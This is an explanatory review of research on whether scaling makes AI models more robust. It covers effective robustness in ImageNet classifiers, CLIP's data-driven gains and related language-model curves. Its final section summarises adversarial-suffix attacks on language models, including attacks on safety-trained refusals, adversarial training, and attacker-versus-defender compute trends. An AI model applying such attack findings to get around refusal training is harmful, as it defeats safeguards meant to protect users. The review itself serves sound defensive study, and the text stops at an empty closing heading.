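# Whether scaling makes AI models more robust

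## Measuring robustness apart from accuracy: the 204-model ImageNet study

Scaling means making a model larger, training it on more data, or using more computation, either during training or while it reasons towards an answer. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs differ from its training data, when someone attacks it, or when it must do the same job correctly many times. Scaling has made AI models far more capable, but researchers have given different answers about whether it also makes them more robust, partly because they define "scaling" and "robustness" differently.

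Some evidence supports the hope that scaling makes AI models more robust. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that prediction error fell smoothly as model size, data and training compute grew. They also tested the models on text from other sources, such as books and Wikipedia. Error on that text was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell in step with error on the training distribution. For image classifiers, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported that larger training sets and larger models "significantly improve the distributional shift robustness". If this holds generally, models will become more robust as they scale, without separate work on robustness.

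A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A natural shift occurs when, for example, one hospital trains a classifier on its own chest X-rays and a second hospital, with different machines and patients, then uses it. The new images are real and unmodified. Researchers create synthetic shifts by adding noise, blur or simulated fog to existing test images. Much of the early research relied on synthetic shifts because they are easy to make and define.

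Adversarial examples are synthetic shifts in which an attacker computes the small change to an image that does the most damage to a particular model's answer. The change can be too slight for a person to notice. A typical test lets each pixel value move by at most 2/255 of its range, which is less than 1%.

### Subtracting what accuracy already explains

Researchers from UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Google Brain compared these kinds of shift in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020). They tested 204 existing models in 213 settings. All the models classified images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Of the 204, 78 were "standard" models, which were trained only on ImageNet and without specific measures to make them robust. Others had a robustness intervention,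 such as training on corrupted or attacked images, and still others were trained on far more data.

The natural shifts included ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, and ImageNetV2, a new test set that three of the researchers had helped collect by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. People score about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so a model's lower score on ImageNetV2 reflects a weakness in the model.

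Comparing two models only by their scores under such a shift can be misleading, as an example from Taori and colleagues shows. One model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under the shift. Another scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher under the shift only because it started 10 points higher on the standard test. Its accuracy fell by 14 points, while the first model's fell by 5.

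Their remedy is to ask how a model does compared with what its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. They call the difference effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. A model with ρ = 0 does exactly as well as expected.

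The baseline β comes from a straight line fitted to the standard models only, with shifted accuracy plotted against standard accuracy on a logit scale. The logit of an accuracy x is ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula as β(x) = expit(w·logit(x) + b), where w and b are the line's slope and intercept and expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. The logit scale is useful because accuracy stops at 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 60% to 61% hardly changes them, and the logit scale reflects this by stretching the ends.

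In an invented example, w = 1 and b = −0.69, so the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. The first model in the earlier pair has 80% standard accuracy, or odds of 4 to 1. Halving these gives 2 to 1, so β = 66.7%. The model scored 75% under the shift, so its effective robustness is +8.3 points. The second model has 90% standard accuracy, or odds of 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, so β = 81.8%. It scored 76% under the shift, so its effective robustness is −5.8 points.

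High effective robustness can still be worthless. Suppose the 80/75 model came from applying some robustness technique to a model that scored 90% on the standard test and 81.8% under the shift. The technique has lifted the model above the line, and the user is worse off on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, relative robustness, which compares a modified model f′ directly with the model f it came from:

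τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

In the invented case τ = 75 − 81.8 = −6.8 points. A useful intervention needs both numbers to be positive.

### What the 204 models showed

Standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost completely. The r² of a linear fit, which is the share of variation the line accounts for, was 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. On still frames from two video collections it was 0.95 and 0.83, and the lower figure came from a small set whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

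Most robustness interventions added nothing on shifts of this kind. Models with special training or modified architectures fell on the same line as the other models, even when they did very well on the synthetic shift they were designed for. One exception was DeepAugment, a technique that trains on distorted versions of images. Combined with AugMix, another way of altering the training images, it added 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Another was adversarial training, which means training on attacked images with their correct labels. It helped on tests that required a model to stay right across neighbouring frames of a video, and effective robustness on one such test averaged 6.7 points. But relative robustness on that test averaged −8.5 points among models built on ResNet-50, a widely used network, which is the same pattern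 as in the invented case above.

Training on more data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. The table shows some of the results Taori and colleagues published for ImageNetV2. The number in a ResNet's name is how many layers it has.

| Model | Training data | Standard accuracy | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 69.8% | +0.5 |
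| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | +0.3 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images in 11,000 classes | 76.2% | +2.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 300 million Google images | 79.2% | −0.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, narrowest | 1 billion Instagram images | 82.7% | +1.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, widest | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.4% | +1.3 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million Google images, with self-training | 88.3% | +1.1 |

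Increasing model size from 18 layers to 152 on the same data raised standard accuracy by more than eight points but left effective robustness near zero. Widening the Instagram network raised standard accuracy by nearly three points without increasing effective robustness.

The gains from data are real but small. Standard models scatter by up to about a point on either side of the line, so a gain of one or two points stands out only slightly. EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model in the collection, lost 7.5 points under the shift, where the line predicted a loss of 8.6. The amount of data also does not explain which models gain. The ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images, about 300 times the usual number, had an effective robustness of −0.23. Another network, trained on the full ImageNet collection of almost 22,000 classes, had an effective robustness of −1.35. Gains were much larger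 on renditions, up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, but the extra training images may well have included paintings and sculptures, in which case the test was hardly a shift for those models.

To isolate the effect of quantity, Taori and colleagues randomly cut the ImageNet training set by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and trained a new model on each subset. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness did not change. Cutting the number of classes to 500, 250 or 125 gave the same result. So more data of the same kind makes a model more accurate on both the standard and the shifted test sets, and something else about the Instagram models' data, perhaps its variety or its labels, must have lifted them above the line. As the researchers point out, though, every training set in the experiment was smaller than ImageNet, and extra data might start to improve effective robustness only once standard accuracy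 is close to its ceiling.

### Moving along the line and rising above it

Scaling can raise accuracy under a shift by moving a model along the line, so that shifted accuracy rises because standard accuracy has risen, or by lifting the model above the line. On the invented line, scaling a model from 80% to 90% standard accuracy raises its shifted accuracy by 15 points, from 66.7% to 81.8%, but leaves its effective robustness at zero. The model has become more robust if robustness means accuracy on shifted data, but not if it means effective robustness. This partly explains how Djolonga and colleagues could credit larger models with more robustness while Taori and colleagues, who found the two studies broadly in agreement, saw architecture add almost nothing beyond accuracy.

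There is a good case for the first reading. A hospital choosing a classifier wants the one that makes the fewest mistakes on its own patients, whether or not the line would have predicted its score. Models further up the line also lose less accuracy under the shift, with the loss in the invented example shrinking from 13.3 points to 8.2.

Effective robustness helps show what caused an improvement. A laboratory that tries a new technique and sees shifted accuracy rise may conclude that the technique makes models robust, when it only makes them more accurate overall. Shifted accuracy is the measure to use when choosing a model, but effective robustness is the one that shows whether scaling improves robustness beyond what gains in ordinary accuracy would predict.

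Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* and found the same linear pattern in small photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures from camera traps. On CIFAR-10.2, a remake of a popular set of small images, the fit had an r² of 0.997 across 1,060 models. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image, fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing the model size, the training time or the amount of training data (random samples of 1% to 80%) moved models only along the line.

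Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical picture of why so many different models lose nearly the same amount of accuracy. Two classes are clouds of points in a space with a great many dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift pushes the clouds in a random direction and changes their spread. In so large a space, a random direction almost never lines up with the one the classifier relies on, so the push affects every classifier about equally. On a scale much like the logit, shifted accuracy is then a linear function of standard accuracy with slope α/γ, where the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ. Departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

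The picture also shows how a model can leave the line. An attacker who knows the classifier pushes in the direction that reduces its accuracy most, rather than at random, so standard accuracy no longer predicts how well the model will do. A model trained on different data may already have learned something about the shift, which can lift it above the line. The first model family to land far above the line was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with their captions.

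Size and training data also have different effects in language models. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 checkpoints saved during training, plotting each model's error on general text against its error on downstream tests such as commonsense questions. Changing the training data moved the whole curve substantially, but changing the model's size had little or no effect on the curve, and larger models sat further along it. This fits well with Kaplan and colleagues' constant penalty on unfamiliar text, since the penalty would not shrink if larger models only moved along a line.

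Some shifts don't produce a line, however. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on breast tissue slides from their training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on slides from a new hospital. A line also fit poorly when the shift was random noise, with an r² of 0.44. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship, so that models with better standard accuracy do worse under the shift.

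A strong overall correlation between standard and shifted accuracy can hide failures on many of the test images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 chest X-ray classifiers on four collections and tested them on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 across all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about three quarters of the total. Models that did better on familiar X-rays therefore tended to do better on the new collection on average, but worse on the X-rays in this subset. The researchers had used an optimisation method to search for such a subset, which is a reason for some suspicion, but random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, so the search had found a real pattern. In a set of drawings and photographs, the largest such subset was only 6% of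 the test images.

### One kind of robustness seldom predicts another

If robustness were a single property, a model above the line on one shift would tend to be above it on others. Taori and colleagues checked this for the nonstandard models. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness on adversarial attacks, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

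One model in the study, for example, was trained on images with altered colour saturation. Its accuracy fell by only 1% on such images, compared with 12% for an ordinary model, but across neighbouring video frames it fell by 18%, compared with 19%. The model had learned to handle saturation specifically. Some kinds of robustness do go together. Resistance to attacks correlated at up to 0.84 with staying right from one video frame to the next, which makes sense because both involve small changes to an image. But no synthetic test predicted robustness on all the natural shifts.

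Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues studied the same question in language models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (December 2025). They took models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them, or trained them a little further, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The training examples came from one of two datasets, and the researchers tested the models on seven others as training went on. For each of the seven, they predicted a model's score from its performance on the dataset it was trained on, subtracted the prediction from the actual score, and checked whether the differences rose and fell together. The method closely resembles effective robustness, except that it follows one model through its training, while Taori and colleagues compared many finished models.

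The study found no clear trend, and the link between one kind of generalisation and another grew no stronger as its models got larger. Scores on two test sets could move together for one model and diverge for another. After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on a sister dataset but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of reworded sentences where guessing would give 50%. The study covers a single task, and its models are small by 2026 standards.

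## CLIP: a large gain in robustness and the search for its cause

CLIP learned from captions instead of the class labels used to train the models that define the ImageNet line. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they looked for text containing any of 500,000 search terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term.

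CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers. Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. The model compares every image in the batch with every caption, which makes about a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. If s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j (the cosine of the angle between their vectors, times a scaling factor), the loss for image i is

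−ln( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) )

This term is close to zero only when the image matches its own caption much better than any other caption in the batch. Each caption has a similar term that compares it with all the images in the batch, and training reduces the average of the two kinds of term. Researchers call this a contrastive loss because the model learns by contrasting real pairs with mismatched ones.

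CLIP can classify photographs given only the names of the classes. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not trained on any of the labelled examples that come with the test. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs.

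### A gain that fades when CLIP adapts to ImageNet

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven natural shifts from the 204-model study. A ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy as the best CLIP model made five times as many mistakes under these shifts as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy. The eight models in the series spanned almost a hundredfold range of training compute, and all had high effective robustness. Larger CLIP models were more accurate, but the high effective robustness came from something all eight shared.

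Some of the gain came from the freedom to choose class names. One video test has a class called "person", which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet model must combine its scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. CLIP can use the word "person". Writing class names to suit each test set added 5 points of effective robustness on average, with most of the increase on a few of the sets.

A model that has never trained on ImageNet also cannot have learned shortcuts that work only there. To see how much this mattered, Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's image encoder unchanged and fitted a simple classifier to its output, using ImageNet's labelled training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy under the seven shifts fell slightly. Accuracy rose noticeably on ImageNetV2, the close copy of ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet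 and 2.8 on sketches.

This change removed almost all of CLIP's effective robustness, mainly because a model with 85.4% standard accuracy is expected to do much better under the shifts than one with 76.2%. Relative robustness was only slightly negative, so the adapted model had lost little of its ability to handle unfamiliar images. It had become much better at ImageNet, but almost none of that improvement carried over to the shifted images. When the researchers fitted the classifier to only a few examples per class, some effective robustness remained, and it shrank as they added more examples.

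Radford and colleagues also doubted that CLIP had solved the general problem. It scored 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which is lower than a basic statistical classifier applied to the raw pixels. CLIP reads digitally rendered text well, and such text is common in its training data, but a search of that data found almost nothing resembling MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization" and depends instead on training data so varied that few test images fall outside it. If so, scaling the data would make unfamiliar inputs rarer without making the model much better at handling them.

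### Eliminating four of five candidate causes

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in so many ways that its scores alone couldn't show which difference made it more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes: the size of the training set, the distribution its images came from, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the contrastive loss.

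They ruled out size because the earlier subsampling experiments had left effective robustness unchanged.

To test the role of language in training, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and real captions, but no suitable dataset existed. They built one, ImageNet-Captions, by tracing 463,622 ImageNet training images back to their original titles, descriptions and tags on the photo-sharing site Flickr. This text names the image's class in 94% of cases. They then trained a CLIP model on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same type of image encoder on the same images and their class labels. Because the images were identical, any difference in robustness would have to come from the captions or the loss used with them.

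They found almost none. On most of the shifts, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Fang and colleagues then gave the text encoder the weights OpenAI had trained on 400 million captions, which raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

But ImageNet-Captions is small, and the best model trained on the captions alone reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. Captions might help only when the images are more varied. So Fang and colleagues also took a dataset on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness, and removed the language from training. The dataset, YFCC-15M, contains almost 15 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions. They started with a model trained on the images without their captions, using SimCLR, which teaches a model to match two altered versions of the same photograph. They then searched the captions for the names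 of ImageNet classes, labelled each image whose caption named exactly one class, and discarded the rest. This left 1.7 million labelled images, about 11% of the total, on which they fine-tuned the model as an ordinary classifier.

The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under the shifts. CLIP trained on the full set with its captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and its effective robustness was similar. Language was therefore not necessary for the gain, except in the word search used to assign labels.

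SimCLR also uses a contrastive loss, so this comparison could not rule out the loss as the cause. Fang and colleagues therefore looked at several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images and found that they had little or no effective robustness.

To test the effect of language at test time, they tried more than a hundred variations on the texts that describe the classes, including some with random words around the class name. A few variations raised effective robustness, but only by making CLIP less accurate. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because random guesses are equally inaccurate on both tests.

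The remaining candidate was the training distribution. Language still contributes indirectly, because captions let developers train on huge numbers of varied images without anyone labeling them.

The argument rules out dataset size as the cause only if the distribution stays fixed. In practice, expanding a web crawl to 400 million images also brings in more places, cameras and styles, so a laboratory that scales its data this way may well see effective robustness rise. Fang and colleagues showed that YFCC produces more effective robustness than ImageNet and attributed this to YFCC's greater diversity. That explanation is plausible, but they did not vary diversity directly, and it remains unclear what kind of diversity matters.

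### Which test counts as standard

Measuring CLIP's robustness relative to its ImageNet accuracy may be unfair to the models it is compared with. Unlike CLIP, those models were trained on data just like the ImageNet test set, so CLIP's ImageNet score is low for a model of its general ability. The trend line for ImageNet models therefore predicts a low score for CLIP under distribution shift, which CLIP easily exceeds.

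Shi and colleagues showed that this choice can reverse which models appear more robust. They built a second standard test from YFCC images, with labels taken from the captions, and compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC. On ImageNetV2, the YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the YFCC test was used instead. The models and their ImageNetV2 scores were the same in both comparisons.

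Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both standard tests at once, which replaces the line with a plane:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x·logit(x) + w_y·logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two standard tests, and the weights w_x, w_y and the constant b come from fitting the plane to many models. Under the new measure, the average effective robustness of YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For CLIP models trained on part of LAION, an open collection of image-text pairs from the web, it fell from 5.96 points to about zero.

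The plane also worked on models that were not used to fit it. This matters because adding a second predictor always improves the fit to the models used for fitting. For ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on renditions.

This doesn't make CLIP any less accurate on sketches, so a user who needs to classify sketches still has good reason to prefer it. Shi and colleagues agree with Fang and colleagues that the data explain CLIP's scores, but deny that the scores show any extra robustness. However, their correction may remove part of the advantage that needs explaining, because a test set drawn from LAION probably contains some drawings and paintings. The method also requires knowing what a model trained on, so it can't be applied to OpenAI's own CLIP, whose training data are private.

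### Removing similar images and removing whole styles

A web-scale training set might contain near-copies of the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches, had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. To find out how much such images mattered, the researchers identified the ImageNet training image most similar to each test sketch and removed every LAION image that was even more similar to that sketch. The remaining data were no closer to the test images than ImageNet is.

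This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the full set. An ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would score roughly 14%, so CLIP kept most of its robustness. Removing the closest matches to six test sets at once gave a similar result.

Some of the same researchers then removed an entire style of image. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled thousands of LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on these labels and used the classifiers at a strict setting to extract 57 million natural images. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images in the wrong style.

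CLIP trained on the natural images scored 17.8% on clean renditions, against 39.6% for CLIP trained on a random 57 million LAION images. On natural test images it scored slightly higher than the other model, 39.7% against 37.0%. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the natural images with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8% and accuracy on natural images hardly changed.

They repeated the comparison with training sets of between 4 million and 57 million images. At every size, the model trained on natural images reached only about 40% of the other model's accuracy on most rendition tests. Adding photographs raised the accuracy of both models but did not close the gap. However, a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings.

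The filtered model kept its effective robustness on ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs. Training on varied photographs is therefore enough for CLIP's robustness to shifts from one kind of photograph to another, but most of its gain on drawings depends on having trained on drawings.

This is consistent with the 2023 result, because removing the images closest to a test sketch of a dog takes away other sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats, chairs and buses. The researchers confirmed this by running the style classifiers on the pruned data from 2023, where at least 6.4% of the 187 million images were still renditions. CLIP can do without close matches to the test images as long as its training data includes plenty of other images in the same style, but it does badly when the style is missing altogether.

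In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by training small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles. They varied the range of styles while keeping the training sets comparable in size. The other styles in the table are clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles.

| Training data | Accuracy on sketches of the tested classes |
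|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes on the list of possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects not on the list | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles helped the model recognise sketches considerably better, even when it had never seen a sketch. Adding sketches of unrelated objects helped further, and the 2023 pruning had left such sketches in the training data. But adding sketches of some of the test classes made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches of the rest, perhaps because it learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has already seen sketched. When the test images were quick doodles, no mixture of other styles produced much generalisation.

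The experiments also suggest a small correction to Fang and colleagues. Both ordinary classifiers and CLIP became more robust as their training data included more styles, but CLIP remained more robust throughout. Captions or the contrastive loss may therefore contribute something, though less than the data.

Evidence on newer vision-language models is thinner. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models, mostly on artificial or staged tests such as photographs with misleading words on them. The only natural shift they tested was ImageNet-A, which consists of unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. SigLIP2, a successor to CLIP, did best overall, but it differs from CLIP in both its loss and its data, so the cause of its lead is unclear. CLIP models with adversarial training scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP, so adversarial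 training again failed to help with a natural shift.

### The same pattern in language models

Researchers can control the training data of language models more easily than they can reconstruct CLIP's. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted a formula to the curves that link a model's loss (its prediction error) on two datasets:

L_y ≈ K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two datasets, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data can reach, and K and κ determine the shape of the curve. The researchers changed one part of the training setup at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. Changing the model size, the length of text a model reads at once, the learning rate or other training settings barely moved the curve. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model, shifted it only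 a little.

Even a very different architecture had a limited effect. Llama is a transformer, the standard design, which compares all the words in a passage with one another. Mamba processes the text in order while updating a running summary. The researchers trained versions of both with about 420 million parameters on roughly 8 billion tokens (pieces of text). With FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value, the average loss on downstream tests was 4.04 for Llama and 3.88 for Mamba. With C4, a more general web collection, it was 4.78 for Llama and 4.75 for Mamba. Changing the architecture moved the loss by at most 0.16, while changing the data moved it by as much as 0.87.

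Low loss on general text did not guarantee low loss on the tests either. Models trained on a version of the Pile had the lowest average loss on general text, at 3.41 compared with about 3.6 for the others, but their average test loss was about 4.7, far worse than that of the FineWeb-Edu models. Variety alone cannot explain this, since the Pile mixes text from many sources and FineWeb-Edu is a narrow selection. Test loss seems to depend on how well the training text suits the tests, much as drawings in CLIP's training data suited tests made of drawings.

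The parallel with images is only partial. ImageNet and ImageNetV2 test the same task with different photographs, but general text and commonsense questions are different tasks, so the curve reflects transfer between tasks as much as robustness to a shift in the data. The models trained for the study are also tiny by 2026 standards. The researchers think larger models are unlikely to behave differently, but they did not rule it out.

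## Attacks on language models: the effects of size, adversarial training and reasoning time

Image classifiers have become harder to attack as researchers made them larger and trained them on more unlabelled images. But according to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), two scaling studies (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023; Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem.

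Howe and colleagues, who first posted their work in 2024, studied the same question in language models. They used ten models from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and models from the newer Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia models are weak by current standards, but all ten were trained on the same text in the same way, so they differ mainly in size.

In six of the seven tasks, the model chooses between two labels. For example, it decides whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, or which of two words is longer. In the seventh, StrongREJECT, a chat model receives harmful questions and should refuse them.

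Classification gives a clean measure of robustness because each item has one right answer, whereas judges disagree about whether an open-ended reply is harmful. The attacks in the study add a short string of mostly meaningless text to the input, which doesn't change the right answer. For example, a spam email with ten stray words at the end is still spam.

The attack success rate here is the share of items the model classified correctly before the attack that it classified incorrectly after it. If a model gets 60 of 100 items right and an attack turns 15 of those answers wrong, the attack success rate is 15/60, or 25%. Counting all 55 answers that are wrong after the attack would mix up the model's lack of robustness with its lack of ability. This would matter a great deal on the harder tasks, where no model reached 75% accuracy even without an attack.

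Howe and colleagues used three attacks. The first adds random text and keeps trying until something works or it reaches a set limit. The second, which is much stronger, uses the model's internal calculations to find the most damaging text. The third builds the text piece by piece without access to the model's internals, keeping the candidates that do the most harm.

### Size without safety training

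On film reviews, the strong attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging which conversation was more harmless, but not on spam.

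Chance accounts for some of this. An earlier post on the project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), reports that robustness varied with the random seed and the exact point at which pretraining stopped. These could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Each Pythia size comes from a single pretraining run, so a dip in robustness at one size may only reflect an unlucky run.

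On StrongREJECT, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently harder to attack. But those models had already gone through safety training, so the result does not isolate the effect of size.

The attacker's compute had a much smoother effect than the size of the model. Howe and colleagues describe it with a straight line on the same kind of logit scale that Taori and colleagues used for accuracy. If p is the attack success rate and C is the compute spent on the attack, then

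p/(1 − p) = B·C^a

where B and a are constants for a given model and task. With an invented a of 0.5, an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time can roughly double that by spending four times as much. In most of the comparisons a was smaller for larger models, so extra spending bought the attacker less, but on spam one attack showed the opposite.

A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the attacker's budget is known. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a search model to resist simple edits, such as misspellings, that push an irrelevant passage to the top of the results. A modest attack succeeded on 9% of the passages they tried. When they ran it for four times as many steps and tested more variants at each step, it succeeded on 78%.

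### What adversarial training adds

Developers rarely release a chat model without safety training, so Howe and colleagues also tested models after adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked examples to a pool, and trained it on 1,000 examples, some clean and some attacked, all with the correct labels. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Accuracy on clean inputs usually held steady or improved.

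Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute. The compute for each example grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so an example takes about 1,500 times as much compute for the largest Pythia model as for the smallest. A larger model is therefore an advantage when examples are scarce, as they are when people have to write the attacks by hand. A smaller model reaches the same robustness with less compute, which makes it the better choice if a program can generate attacks with little compute.

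Larger models that started out more robust stayed ahead during training, but they did not pull further ahead.

Real attackers may use a method the developer never trained against. After training on the strong attack, models of every size also resisted the weaker piece-by-piece attack. When Howe and colleagues moved the added text from the end of the input to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. With the text at the beginning, no model size resisted reliably, although the researchers ran this computationally intensive test with only one random seed. The models had perhaps learned, in part, to discount text at the end of the input.

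Smaller models gained more than larger ones in one kind of transfer, from training only against random text to facing the strong attack. The attack's success rate against the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models had little left to learn from such a simple attack. Their 2024 post, which covered models of up to about 1 billion parameters, reported the opposite trend, so this result deserves some caution.

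### When attacker and defender both spend more

If more compute helps both sides, the outcome depends on whose spending goes further. For each model size, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute spent on adversarial training against the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

A = k·D^s

where D is the defender's compute, A is the attacker's and k is a constant that sets the height of the line. With a slope of 1, a defender who doubles D forces the attacker to double A. With a slope below 1, the attacker can keep the same success rate by less than doubling.

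With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, each time the defender doubles its compute, the attacker needs 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much to keep the same success rate. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times its original compute and the attacker needs only 32 times its own. If both sides doubled their compute each time, attacks would succeed more and more often.

The slopes were below 1 for every model size the researchers studied, which means that the balance shifts toward the attacker as both sides use more compute. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. Attacks can still require a lot of compute, because the attacker's figure covers only a single input, while a developer does adversarial training once and benefits every time someone attacks the model.

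Howe and colleagues nevertheless think that defenders could eventually gain the advantage, because the lines for larger models are higher on the plot. With the same amount of adversarial training compute, a larger model takes more compute to attack. Suppose a defender quadruples the compute used for adversarial training. On the same model, with a slope of 0.5, the attacker needs twice as much compute as before. If the defender also switches to a larger model whose line is three times as high, the attacker needs six times as much. The attacker's compute then has to grow by more than the defender's adversarial training compute, even though each line still has a slope of 0.5.

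This extrapolation assumes that the lines keep rising well beyond 12 billion parameters and that attackers don't find a more efficient method. It also leaves out pretraining the larger model, since the plot counts only adversarial training. As the researchers point out, a more capable model is a more attractive target, so attackers may be willing to spend more on it. However, the researchers generated their training attacks rather inefficiently, and a better method could improve the slope for the defender.

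### Newer evidence on size

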